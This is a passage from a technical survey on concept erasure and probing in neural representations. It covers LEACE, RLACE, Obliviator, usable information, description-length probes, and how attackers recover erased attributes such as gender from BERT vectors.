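This also corrects the argument in *Null It Out* that a final linear layer can't use a linearly guarded attribute. The layer's scores contain nothing a linear predictor could use, but a language model uses those scores to choose its output from far more than two tokens.

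### More than four regions

Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the example to any number of dividing lines, or hyperplanes in higher dimensions. Take vectors θ₁, …, θ_K and the hyperplanes through the origin that are perpendicular to them. Together these hyperplanes cut the space into regions, and each region has its own pattern of signs for the products $\theta_i^\top x$. The theorem assumes that all points in the same region have the same value of Z, which the paper calls a K-Voronoi distribution. Then, for every positive η, some multiclass log-linear classifier satisfies

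$$I_V(\hat Y\to Z) > 1-\eta,$$

where V is the log-linear family, even if the vectors are guarded over V. The bound of 1 bit presupposes that the two values of Z are equally common. Otherwise the maximum is the entropy H(Z).

To construct the classifier, give each region j its own label. Write $s_{ji}$ for the sign of $\theta_i^\top x$ in region j, and let the label's weight vector be $\alpha\sum_i s_{ji}\theta_i$. For a point x in region j, the score of label j exceeds the score of any other label m by

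$$\alpha\sum_i (s_{ji}-s_{mi})\,\theta_i^\top x.$$

The term for hyperplane i is zero if the two regions lie on the same side of it and $2|\theta_i^\top x|$ if they lie on opposite sides. At least one hyperplane separates any two different regions, so the sum is positive and the classifier picks label j. The observer then only needs to learn which value of Z goes with each label.

The ratio between the softmax probabilities of labels j and m is e raised to this score difference, so it grows without bound as α grows. The paper incorrectly gives the limit of this ratio as 1. The theorem still holds because the next step of the proof uses the limit of label j's probability, which is 1. For the predicted label, any positive α is enough, because only the order of the scores matters.

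The theorem also states that a classifier with K labels exists, but the construction needs one label for each region that contains data. Two axes already make four regions, and K hyperplanes can make as many as 2ᴷ.

The assumption becomes less restrictive as the number of labels grows. For any finite set of vectors in which no two point in exactly the same direction, enough hyperplanes will give every vector its own region, and the assumption holds automatically. The classifier then has one label per vector, and the observer just looks up the answer. The theorem is informative only when a few regions suffice, as in the example with four quadrants. It is also an existence result, so experiments are needed to determine whether a classifier trained to predict occupations would form such regions.

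To restore the guarantee, one can erase against a larger family that contains every composition of a K-label linear classifier with a linear observer. The composition condition then holds by construction. But these compositions are small non-linear networks, so even for a softmax classifier with linear scores, the guarantee requires erasing against non-linear predictors.

### Independence as the limiting case

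If V contains every predictor, usable information equals mutual information, and it is zero exactly when h(X) and Z are statistically independent. Xu and colleagues prove that independence implies zero usable information for every family with optional ignorance, so the families no longer have to share their constants. The data-processing inequality extends this guarantee to every later classifier, with any number of labels, and to any number of decisions taken together. It also implies that if I(h(X);Z) is below ε, so is the mutual information between Z and anything computed from h(X).

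*LEACE* conjectures that finding a non-destructive edit that stops a general non-linear attacker is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. The motivation for this conjecture is that the protection from kernel-based erasure methods did not carry over well from one kernel to another.

Erasing a concept Z is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and extraction can be infeasible in the worst case because a vector may encode Z cryptographically. Suppose part of the vector is an encrypted message that contains both Z and some other useful fact. Deleting the message removes both. To remove Z alone, an eraser would apparently have to decrypt the message, which is infeasible under standard assumptions about computational complexity.

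This argument supports the conjecture but does not prove it. If one block of the message encrypts Z and nothing else, an engineer who knows this can delete the block without being able to read it. Erasing Z is then easier than extracting it, but only because the engineer knows how the data were made, and the conjecture allows for that exception.

In the cryptographic case, no feasible predictor can read Z from the encrypted message without the key, so the unedited vectors are already guarded against such predictors. The difficulty lies in achieving full independence, or in guarding against an attacker who has a key that the eraser lacks. The case therefore does not settle whether one can efficiently protect ordinary representations against every feasible attacker, which remains an open question.

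### What perfect erasure costs

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) sets computation aside and asks how much information about X can remain when h(X) is independent of Z. It makes the following assumptions:

- The eraser sees the representation but not the concept label.
- X, h(X) and Z each have finitely many possible values.
- No value of X occurs with two different labels, so X determines Z.
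- X has more possible values than Z.

Under these assumptions an eraser can always achieve independence and still keep some information. The paper derives this from earlier results on privacy, but counting equations also shows it. Let h(X) be a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + v(x). The coin is independent of Z if

$$\sum_x p(x,z)\,v(x) = 0 \quad\text{for every label } z.$$

There is one equation for each label and one unknown v(x) for each value of X. With more unknowns than equations, a non-zero solution exists, and we can scale it down until all the probabilities are valid. This v varies with x, because a non-zero constant wouldn't satisfy the equations, so the coin carries some information about X.

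The upper limit on what remains follows from the chain rule for mutual information. Because h sees only X, it has no further information about Z once X is known, and therefore

$$I(h(X);X) = I(h(X);Z) + I(h(X);X\mid Z) \le I(h(X);Z) + H(X\mid Z).$$

With perfect erasure the first term is zero, so at most H(X|Z) bits of information about X remain. Since X determines Z, H(X|Z) equals H(X) − H(Z), so perfect erasure removes at least H(Z) bits, the entropy of the concept. The same inequality shows that each bit kept beyond H(X|Z) means keeping at least one bit about the concept.

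A map can reach the limit if the groups have the same probabilities in some order. Suppose two groups are equally common. One takes the values x₁ and x₂ with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the other takes x₃ and x₄ with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. A map that sends x₁ and x₄ to a, and x₂ and x₃ to b, gives both groups outputs a and b with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so the output is independent of the group. It keeps 0.881 of the original 1.881 bits, a loss of exactly one bit.

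When the groups' probabilities differ, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* states that perfect erasure is still possible with a random map, but that no map can reach the limit. The proof, however, assumes that each input has a single fixed output. A random map can in fact reach it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have probability ½ each in one group, and x₃ and x₄ have probabilities ¾ and ¼ in the other. Use three outputs as follows:

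| Input | Output a | Output b | Output c |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| x₃ | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both groups the outputs have probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, so they are independent of the concept. Anyone who knows the group can recover the input from the output, so the map keeps all of H(X|Z), or 0.906 bits. The paper's method often uses one of the groups' distributions as the common target, and the better choice here keeps only 0.656 bits. For any finite number of groups, splitting the outputs finely enough makes them independent of the concept and keeps all of H(X|Z), so under the paper's assumptions the minimum information loss is always exactly H(Z).

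Perfect erasure of gender need remove only a small part of the information about X, but mutual information with X is a poor measure of what one wants to keep. If each of the 397,340 biographies is equally likely and has its own vector, X has an entropy of 18.6 bits, and the erasure need remove less than 1 bit. Now suppose four kinds of input are equally common: male nurses, male surgeons, female nurses and female surgeons. One map merges male nurses with female nurses, and male surgeons with female surgeons. Another merges male nurses with female surgeons, and male surgeons with female nurses. Both erase gender perfectly and keep 1 bit about X, but the first keeps occupation completely, while the second makes it impossible to predict occupation better than chance.

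For a task label Y there is a limit of its own. If h(X) is independent of Z, then

$$I(h(X);Y) \le I(h(X);Y\mid Z) \le H(Y\mid Z).$$

Suppose half of the people are men, and 90% of the men and 10% of the women are professors. Let Y be whether a person is a professor. Y has an entropy of 1 bit, but only 0.469 bits remain once gender is known, so a representation independent of gender can contain at most 0.469 bits about Y. Linear guardedness imposes no such limit, because a map can make a representation linearly guarded without losing any information.

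Perfect erasure also requires knowing the probability of every value of X in each group, which amounts to knowing how the data were generated. The result is therefore compatible with the conjecture in *LEACE*. For real vectors, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* has to estimate these probabilities from samples. If every vector in a sample occurs only once and the two groups are the same size, any one-to-one pairing of the men's vectors with the women's erases gender perfectly on that sample, but the pairing doesn't specify how to transform a new vector.

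## Measuring usable information with trained probes

The definition of usable information refers to the best predictor in a family V and to a whole population. An experimenter has a finite sample and whatever probe the training procedure happens to find. The usual estimate comes from training a probe q on one part of the data, measuring its log loss on m examples outside that part, and subtracting this held-out loss from the entropy of the labels:

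$$\hat I = H(Z) - \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m -\log_2 q(z_i\mid x_i).$$

For English parts of speech, for example, Pimentel and colleagues measured a label entropy of 3.61 bits and a held-out loss of 0.23 bits for a probe trained on BERT vectors, so the estimated usable information is 3.38 bits.

Chance variation in the test set is the easiest error to control. If the per-example loss has a standard deviation of 1 bit, 10,000 test examples give a standard error of 0.01 bits. The test set must not be used to choose the probe.

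The probe itself is a bigger problem. Let L(q) be its expected log loss over the whole population. If V can output the true label proportions, then

$$H(Z)-L(q) = I_V(X\to Z) - \big[L(q)-H_V(Z\mid X)\big].$$

The bracketed term is how far the probe falls short of the best predictor in V. It can't be negative, so the held-out estimate can be too high only because of test noise.

Loss on the training data has the opposite bias, because a fitted probe also fits chance patterns in its sample. Standard large-sample theory gives the size of both biases for a linear probe with d weights, N training examples, a binary concept and no penalty on the weights. If the vectors contain no information about the concept, the estimate will be about d/(2N) nats on the training data and −d/(2N) nats on new data. With 768 coordinates, a common size for BERT vectors, and 10,000 examples, that is an error of 0.055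 bits in either direction. A held-out estimate of zero is therefore compatible with about 0.055 bits of real usable information.

In *Bird's Eye*, Hou and Sachan (2021) estimated the mutual information between BERT vectors and vectors that represent a sentence's syntax tree. They took the estimate directly from the training objective instead of using held-out data, on the grounds that their network was very simple. Simple networks can overfit too, but they also ran a useful check. When they replaced BERT's vectors with random ones, the estimate was less than a thousandth of the estimate between the tree vectors and a slightly noisy copy of those vectors.

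### The sample bound

Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the empirical usable information of a sample can be from the population value. They assume that every log probability a predictor in V can output lies between −B and B. For any δ below ½, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

$$\big|I_V-\hat I_V\big| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The term $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family's log probabilities can match random signs on N examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

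Xu and colleagues work this out for linear regression. The representation and the target are vectors with lengths of at most $k_x$ and $k_y$, each prediction is a normal distribution with variance 1, and the weights and the constant together have a norm of at most 1. The bound becomes

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{4N}}\Big(1+4\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big),\qquad M=(k_x+k_y)^2+\log 2\pi.$$

With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and both lengths at most 1, M is 5.84 and the bound is 0.315 nats, which holds with a probability of at least 90%. But usable information can't exceed 0.5 nats here, since it is at most half the variance of a target no longer than 1. An estimate of zero would thus rule out only about the top third of the possible range. Lowering the bound to 0.01 nats would take about 10 million examples. If the representation vectors can be up to 10 units long, the bound for 10,000 examples is 6.6 nats,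 so an estimate of zero would rule out nothing.

The theorem also applies only to the predictor with the lowest loss on the sample itself, so it does not cover a trained probe's held-out loss. For linear probes with a convex loss, standard algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the lowest sample loss, but there is no such guarantee for neural networks. The theorem does not cover ordinary linear classifiers with unlimited weights either, because they can give the correct label a probability arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite B exists.

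Such bounds have to hold for the worst possible data, and actual errors are usually much smaller. Still, with a dataset of ordinary size, this theorem isn't enough to certify that an eraser left less than 0.01 bits.

### A weak probe has opposite effects on the two claims

Suppose a probe extracts 0.4 bits about gender from some vectors. A better probe could only raise this figure, so, apart from test noise, the vectors contain at least 0.4 bits that probes in V can extract. A poorly trained probe can therefore still show that the information is present, though it underestimates the amount.

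Suppose an attacker extracts 0.005 bits about gender from erased vectors, and the experimenter concludes that the map 0.01-guards gender. A better attacker could extract more, perhaps well above 0.01 bits. Poor training therefore makes the conclusion too optimistic, because the held-out score is a lower limit on the information that remains and guardedness requires an upper limit.

The measured amount removed is the difference between two estimates, so it can be too high or too low. Suppose an eraser reduces usable information from 0.94 to 0.20 bits, which removes 0.74 bits. If the probe underestimates usable information by 0.02 bits before erasure and the attacker underestimates it by 0.18 bits afterwards, the measurements are 0.92 and 0.02 bits, and the eraser appears to have removed 0.90 bits. This can easily happen by accident, because the concept may lie along an obvious direction before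 erasure but leave only a faint signal afterwards, and training settings that suited the original vectors may work poorly on the edited ones.

An attacker's failure is more convincing if the same attacker can detect a signal that the experimenter planted in the erased vectors. Even then, the test covers only the kind of signal planted.

### Erasers fitted to a sample

The eraser also has a sampling problem, because LEACE equalizes the class means of the sample it was fitted on, which differ from the true means. He et al. estimate how much of the true difference remains on new data, but they offer the result as an order of magnitude, not a theorem.

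Work in whitened coordinates, where each coordinate has a variance of about 1 within each class. Let Δ be the true difference between the two class means and $\hat\Delta=\Delta+\xi$ its estimate from n examples, of which a share p have the concept. Each coordinate of the error ξ has a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). The eraser deletes the direction of $\hat\Delta$. If $\hat P$ is the projection onto that direction, the true difference that remains is

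$$(I-\hat P)\Delta = (I-\hat P)(\hat\Delta-\xi) = -(I-\hat P)\xi,$$

because the projection leaves nothing of $\hat\Delta$. Only estimation error is left, spread over the other d − 1 coordinates, so

$$\lVert(I-\hat P)\Delta\rVert^2 \approx \frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

If the original signal was large compared with the error, its strength no longer affects the result, which depends on the number of dimensions relative to the sample size.

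We can convert this to usable information with the earlier approximation of R²/2 nats. When the difference between the means is small, R² is about p(1 − p) times the squared length of that difference, so (d − 1)/(2n) nats remain for any p. An eraser fitted to 10,000 vectors with 768 coordinates therefore leaves about 0.055 bits for linear predictors. To get below 0.01 bits, it must be fitted to about 55,000 vectors.

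An attacker also has to learn from a sample, and its shortfall follows the same formula. If the attacker is an unpenalised linear probe with no more training examples than the eraser had, its expected log loss on new data will be no better than that of always predicting the majority proportions, even though the information is present.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on CelebA, which has 202,599 celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling". They used 768-coordinate vectors from four image models. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in every case. On new photographs, linear attackers had an average AUROC between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model.

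The first result was certain in advance, because when the class means are equal in the fitting sample, an optimally trained linear probe outputs a constant there. This would happen whether the eraser had been fitted on a hundred photographs or a million, and even if the labels were random. A probe at chance on the fitting data confirms that the code works, but it is no evidence about photographs outside that sample.

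The second result is close to what the approximation suggests. The eraser learned from roughly 93,000 photographs. With that many, and with normally distributed classes, an ideal linear score would reach an AUROC of about 0.55 for an evenly split attribute and 0.58 for one that occurs in a tenth of the photographs. The attackers had to learn the leftover direction from only about a quarter as many photographs, so slightly lower scores are unsurprising.

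The experiment used separate data for the eraser, the attacker and the test, and no person appeared in more than one set. If different photographs of the same person had appeared in both the attacker's data and the test data, the attacker could have learned to recognise that person and repeat their label.

### Control tasks and memorisation

The main probing studies differ in how they limit the probe. Hewitt and Liang made an early attempt to choose the limit systematically, using control tasks that give each word in the vocabulary a random label. For part-of-speech probes, cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and raised selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task, from 4.5 to 16.6 points. Stronger penalties on the weights and fewer training sentences also helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during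 training, was the most popular way of limiting probes but did not help consistently.

The choice is harder for syntax. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's parent in a dependency tree, the word it grammatically depends on. The control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one rule for every sentence, which is to attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words without a hidden layer, reached 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A network with one hidden layer reached 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. The bilinear probe is more selective but about three points less accurate on real syntax, and it isn't obvious that the network gains those points only by memorising.

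Pimentel and colleagues object to preferring selective probes. In a control task for parts of speech, a word such as "love" has the same label every time it appears, although in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best solution is then a lookup table that has no learned parameters and guesses the most common label for new words. The preference rewards probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising.

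Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe itself could learn them, but a probe still has to recognise the word from its vector. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested whether control accuracy depends only on the probe by replacing the trained language model with a random one. Control accuracy dropped substantially with all three of the paper's probing methods. The representation therefore also contributes to the control score.

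In terms of usable information, the random label is another concept, and a network that predicts it on held-out text has found real information about the word's identity. Selectivity compares how well one family V predicts two concepts. It doesn't correct an error in the estimate for either, but it helps show whether V is so large that a high score is weak evidence of how the representation arranges grammar. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies this method to part-of-speech probes on the MasakhaPOS dataset.

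### Effort and the amount of data

Pimentel and colleagues instead used deep networks, choosing the depth, width and dropout by random search. They compared the results with those from simpler representations of the same words. They call the difference in log loss the gain, which in theory is the information that the sentence adds once the word is known.

For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, BERT showed a gain over fastText in all eleven languages, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 bits in English, about 12% of the label entropy. For parts of speech, the gains ranged from −0.13 bits in Turkish, which is impossible for a true gain, to 0.27 bits in Korean. Each estimated gain is a difference between two held-out losses, so it can be too high or too low, as can an estimate of how much information an eraser removes.

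The limit on data shows up most clearly in a second comparison. A one-hot vector has a separate coordinate for every word in the vocabulary, so it identifies the word exactly, and fastText can't contain more information about the word than that. But a probe has to learn about each coordinate separately:

| Parts of speech | Training words | Log loss, one-hot | Log loss, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
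| Tamil | 6,329 | 1.57 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.35 bits | 0.11 bits |

With perfect probes, the one-hot column could never be higher than the other. The 1.10-bit gap in Tamil therefore arises because the one-hot probe is imperfect. The gap is much smaller in Czech, which is consistent with a shortage of data as the cause.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this rather than treat it as a nuisance. They imagine that Alice knows the vectors and their labels, Bob knows only the vectors, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, the message length would equal the probe's total log loss. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message needs extra bits to account for it.

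In the online code, Alice and Bob agree on an architecture and a training procedure. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both train a probe on them, and Alice uses its probabilities to encode the next 0.1%. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue with larger blocks until Bob has every label. After the first block, each label is encoded with a probe that has not been trained on it, so the message is short if the probe learns from few examples.

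The variational code directly counts the bits needed to send the weights. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution, and the total code length is the expected log loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the weights and a prior agreed in advance. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to the part-of-speech task and its control, with a network that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The training text contained about 950,000 words. In each cell, the real task comes before the control:

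| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

The most instructive layer is layer 0, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The probe needs nothing more to predict the random labels, so it is more accurate on them than on real parts of speech. Yet the message encoding the real labels is much shorter, because memorising the random labels takes the probe far more effort.

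The online code length has a simple relation to usable information. If retraining brings the probe's loss towards the lowest in its family, then

$$L_{\text{online}} = N\,H_V(Z\mid X) + \text{cost of learning}.$$

Voita and Titov estimate the difficulty of learning by subtracting the total loss of a probe trained on all the data from the code length. Two representations can have the same usable information for V and still differ in this difficulty, so it is a reasonable candidate for the "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues asked for. Code lengths were also more stable than accuracies across ten probe settings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses description-length probes.

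Pimentel and Cotterell measured Bayesian mutual information, which depends on the amount of training data. They trained probes on anything from a single word to a whole treebank (a collection of sentences annotated for grammar) in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. The probes were linear models and networks with one or two layers. They used the single most probable set of weights for each probe, because averaging over all plausible weights, as a fully Bayesian probe would, is infeasible here. In practice, finding that set amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights.

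The curves show how quickly each representation becomes useful. In English, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, made more information available than BERT or RoBERTa, another relative. Random word vectors improved slowly but came close to fastText with enough data, as expected if both identify the word. The curves for parts of speech had nearly levelled off in English, Basque and Turkish, but those for dependency labels were still rising, so their final values are probably well below the usable information for the probe family.

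Pimentel and Cotterell prefer their measure to description length because total code length grows without limit as the dataset grows. Dividing by the number of labels largely solves this problem, because the code length per label approaches $H_V(Z\mid X)$ if the extra length due to learning grows more slowly than the dataset. The learning curve does, however, show where that extra length arises, which a single total does not.

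### The dispute over the family

Pimentel and Cotterell also object to limiting probes by their form. They consider the common restriction to linear probes arbitrary and would rather limit how much information about the task a probe has in advance. Hewitt and Liang would keep the form limited, while Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for using the strongest probe available.

Part of this disagreement disappears once it is clear whether a study claims that information is present or that it has been removed. A larger probe family normally has at least as much usable information as a smaller one, so success with a small family is stronger evidence of presence, and a limit on what a large family can extract is stronger evidence of removal. A study that uses the same family for both claims will usually have weak evidence for one of them.

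An attacker will use the strongest predictor that its data and computing power allow, so the 2020 advice seems right for privacy. It is less helpful for someone who wants to know what a network can do with its own vectors. For that case, *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* proposes that the probe should have the same form as the component that reads the representation.

This makes the choice of V much less arbitrary, but it doesn't settle where the component ends. A vector inside BERT goes to an attention head, whose output goes through further layers. A probe built as one head measures what that head could extract, but the rest of the network could extract more, much as the four-label classifier revealed a linearly guarded concept. If the component is the whole remaining network, V becomes very large again. Pimentel and colleagues note that with a sufficiently expressive component,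 their principle leads back to measuring all the information in the representation.

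## Erasure experiments with attackers from other families

After adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg could still recover race by using a new attacker with the same architecture as their adversary. An attacker from a different predictor family is a harder test for an eraser, which Xu and colleagues ran in 2020.

Xu and colleagues used three datasets common in fairness research, Adult (census records), German (credit applicants) and Heritage (health insurance data), to produce vectors that don't reveal a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. The usual method trains an encoder against an adversary. They show that, under some assumptions, this minimises the information about the attribute that the adversary's own family can use. To test attackers from other families too, they trained encoders against several families of neural networks and attacked each set of vectors with every family.

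An attacker usually extracted the least information from vectors erased against its own family. This comparison is sound because it keeps the attacker and the baseline entropy fixed. If one family had contained all the others, complete erasure against it would have protected the vectors from every attacker. So either no family contained all the others, or the encoders left substantial usable information in the vectors.

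### A classifier trained to leak gender

Ravfogel and colleagues guarded the BERT biographies with RLACE, then measured how much a classifier's decisions on the guarded vectors reveal about gender. In theory, a yes-or-no decision is safe if the vectors are guarded against discretised models, but a decision among four labels may still reveal gender.

Their ordinary classifier learns to predict profession, and a second log-linear model predicts gender from the predicted profession alone. They trained their adversarial classifier jointly with the gender model to sort biographies into whatever labels best predict gender, regardless of profession. Choosing the highest-scoring label isn't differentiable, so they left this step out during training. Restoring it for testing did not raise the loss.

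For two labels, Ravfogel and colleagues drew 15 random pairs of professions and tested on held-out biographies. The unguarded vectors provided a lot of usable information about gender for some values of δ, the fixed probability in the discretised models. The adversarial classifier's decisions provided less, though more than zero, and the profession classifier's provided much less still. They take the leak from the adversarial classifier as a sign that RLACE's projection doesn't generalise perfectly to new biographies. The leak is compatible with the binary theorem, which only guarantees that a decision leaks no more than discretised models could extract from the vectors directly.

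They then gave the adversarial classifier between 2 and 64 labels. With 4 to 8 labels, it recovered gender almost completely. They report this test only for the adversarial classifier, so it is unknown how much gender information a classifier trained on all 28 professions would reveal.

The result still makes the multiclass theorem more interesting, because the theorem holds trivially when every vector has its own label, but here a few labels were enough. The adversarial classifier and the gender model together form a small neural network with one hidden unit per label, so the experiment is also a successful non-linear attack on RLACE.

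### An ordinary classifier after LEACE

The 2023 *LEACE* paper reports how erasure affects ordinary profession predictions on the same biographies. It measures fairness by the true-positive-rate gap, which is based on the difference, within each profession, between the share of men and the share of women whom the classifier recognises correctly. The gap is the root mean square of these differences over all professions.

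Erasure lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier then raised the gap to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement.

This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which makes the average vectors of men and women equal overall. Male and female nurses can still have different averages, and the gap compares men and women within a profession. Audits within a task label address this difference. A classifier refitted after the erasure can use the differences that remain, while one fitted before it isn't adapted to them. The low figure of 0.084 therefore applies to one particular classifier and doesn't limit the gap that other classifiers could show on the same erased vectors.

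### A dependence measure for non-linear functions

RLACE and LEACE protect only against linear predictors. Two papers from 2026 also try to remove non-linear traces of a concept, both using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

HSIC generalises a quantity from linear erasure. Square the entries of the cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ and add them up. The sum is zero exactly when the vectors are linearly guarded. HSIC is the same sum with functions of the vector in place of its coordinates. A kernel, which is a formula that scores how similar two vectors are, implicitly specifies these functions, and there may be infinitely many. For n examples the estimate is

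$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K\,C\,L\,C).$$

Here K contains the similarities between the vectors, L contains those between the labels, and C is a matrix that subtracts averages. The estimate is large if similar vectors tend to share a label.

Take the four points (±1, ±1) once more, where the concept is whether the signs agree, and the kernel $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/4)$. The similarity is 1 for a point and itself, 0.37 for neighbouring corners and 0.14 for opposite corners. Opposite corners share a label and neighbouring ones don't. After centring, a pair with the same label counts as +½ and a pair with different labels as −½, so the average over all pairs is

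$$\tfrac12\big(\tfrac14\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 0.14 - \tfrac12\cdot 0.37\big) \approx 0.05.$$

With the linear kernel $x^\top x'$, the three similarities are 2, 0 and −2, and the result is zero, as it must be for linearly guarded points.

The first kernel is characteristic, so HSIC over the whole population is zero only if the vector and the concept are independent. A small positive value doesn't guarantee that little information remains, because HSIC also depends on the vector's scale. Multiplying all the coordinates by 0.1 loses no information but lowers HSIC from 0.05 to about 0.00001. Both papers normalise the vectors so that an encoder can't lower HSIC by shrinking them.

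Even at a fixed scale, a small HSIC mainly restricts smooth functions. A function's norm is larger when the function changes more abruptly. If HSIC is 0.0001, a function of norm 1 can have a covariance of at most 0.01, the square root of HSIC, with the indicator of a label. A function of norm 50 can have a covariance of up to 0.5, the covariance of a ±1 decision rule that predicts a balanced label perfectly. Low HSIC is therefore close to a guarantee against another restricted family, functions with small norms.

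### Obliviator: erasure in rounds

Older kernel-based erasers linearly remove the concept from the features of one kernel. This stops linear predictors that use those features, but not an attacker that applies another non-linear function to them. Akbari and colleagues designed Obliviator to stop even an attacker that chooses its function after the erasure.

Obliviator works in rounds. Let $X_i$ be the input to round i, starting with the original vector X, and let $E_i$ be the output of a small neural network that receives $X_i$. Training minimises

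$$\mathrm{HSIC}(E_i,Z) - \tau_1\,\mathrm{HSIC}(E_i,X_i) - \tau_2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(E_i,X) - \tau_3\,\mathrm{HSIC}(E_i,Y),$$

where the τs are positive weights. The first term removes the concept and the others preserve useful information. The "unsupervised" version leaves out the last term because it has no task labels. The input X can partly stand in for them, but then the network has no reason to favour information about the task over anything else in the vector.

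After training the network, Obliviator solves an eigenvalue problem to find the kernel functions of $E_i$ that covary most strongly with $X_i$, X and, if available, Y, while having zero covariance with the concept's features in the training data. The values of these functions become the input to the next round. This step is meant to make useful information more prominent, so that the next network is more likely to keep it. The rounds continue until attackers score close to the majority baseline.

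Akbari and colleagues also tried to erase gender with one network and no rounds. Whether the network had one or four hidden layers, gender and profession accuracy fell at first, then levelled off and fluctuated, and gender was not fully erased.

### When the attacker is the problem

Akbari and colleagues attacked Obliviator mainly with a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, in seven settings, and a neural network with two hidden layers, trained three times. They report the highest accuracy of these ten runs. On the BERT biographies, they also tried random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and a network with five hidden layers. These were no stronger than the main attackers.

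One experiment with Obliviator gives a good reason to use several attackers. After erasure with a single four-layer encoder, neural attackers predicted gender at chance, but a support vector machine scored about 80%. Obliviator's eigenvalue step then reduced the number of dimensions in the same vectors, and neural attackers retrained on the result matched the support vector machine. By the data-processing inequality, this step can't have added information about gender, so the networks had failed the first time because the vectors were hard to train on.

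With Obliviator's full procedure, the five-layer network's accuracy fell to nearly chance even on its own training data. Akbari and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors of men and women now overlap, because a flexible network would otherwise memorise the labels. That is plausible, but difficulty in training could produce the same result, as it had with the single encoder.

Akbari and colleagues conclude that Obliviator consistently achieves full erasure, citing the fact that zero HSIC implies independence. But this requires HSIC to be exactly zero over the whole population, and Obliviator only lowers an estimate of it. If the final function still gives different biographies different vectors, a lookup table could recover every gender label in the collection, even if no smooth function can. They acknowledge that optimal non-linear erasure with a theoretical guarantee remains an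 open problem.

### What the erasure costs

The last few points of accuracy take the longest to remove. On the BERT biographies, the unsupervised version took 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to the baseline. When BERT had first been fine-tuned on professions, the drop from 63% to the baseline took 4,226 of the 4,364 seconds.

The cost to the task depends on the data. Akbari and colleagues varied it with tweets, using vectors from DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emoji. Sentiment was the task and race, inferred from dialect, was the concept. In the 80% split, for example, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table gives sentiment accuracy at successive stages of unsupervised erasure:

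| Attacker's accuracy on race | 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Erasure lowers accuracy by less than one point when race and sentiment are unrelated, but by almost 15 points in the 80% split. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the true dependence. But even a perfect estimate wouldn't eliminate this loss, because race and sentiment are actually related in the skewed data.

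Requiring a decision to be independent of race can make some loss of accuracy unavoidable. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and 80% of the tweets in one and 20% in the other are happy. An independent decision must answer "happy" for the same share q of each group. It can then be right for at most 1 − |0.8 − q| of the first group and 1 − |0.2 − q| of the second. For any q, the average of these is at most 70%. The limit is 80% for the 70% split and 90% for the 60% split. If the test tweets have the same split as the training tweets, the 57.8% in the table is far below the limit, so most of that loss comes from the method rather than from requiring independence.

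The results also depend on the original representation. On vectors from the larger language model DeepSeek-LLM-7B, supervised Obliviator reduced gender accuracy to the baseline with only a mild loss of profession accuracy.

Erasure also narrowed the true-positive-rate gap between men and women, from 0.157 to 0.046 on BERT vectors. The two papers use different profession classifiers, so this result is not directly comparable to the refitted LEACE result, though it looks much better. A smaller gap is also easier to achieve at lower accuracy, since a classifier that gives every biography the same profession would have no gap.

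### Perfect non-linear guardedness

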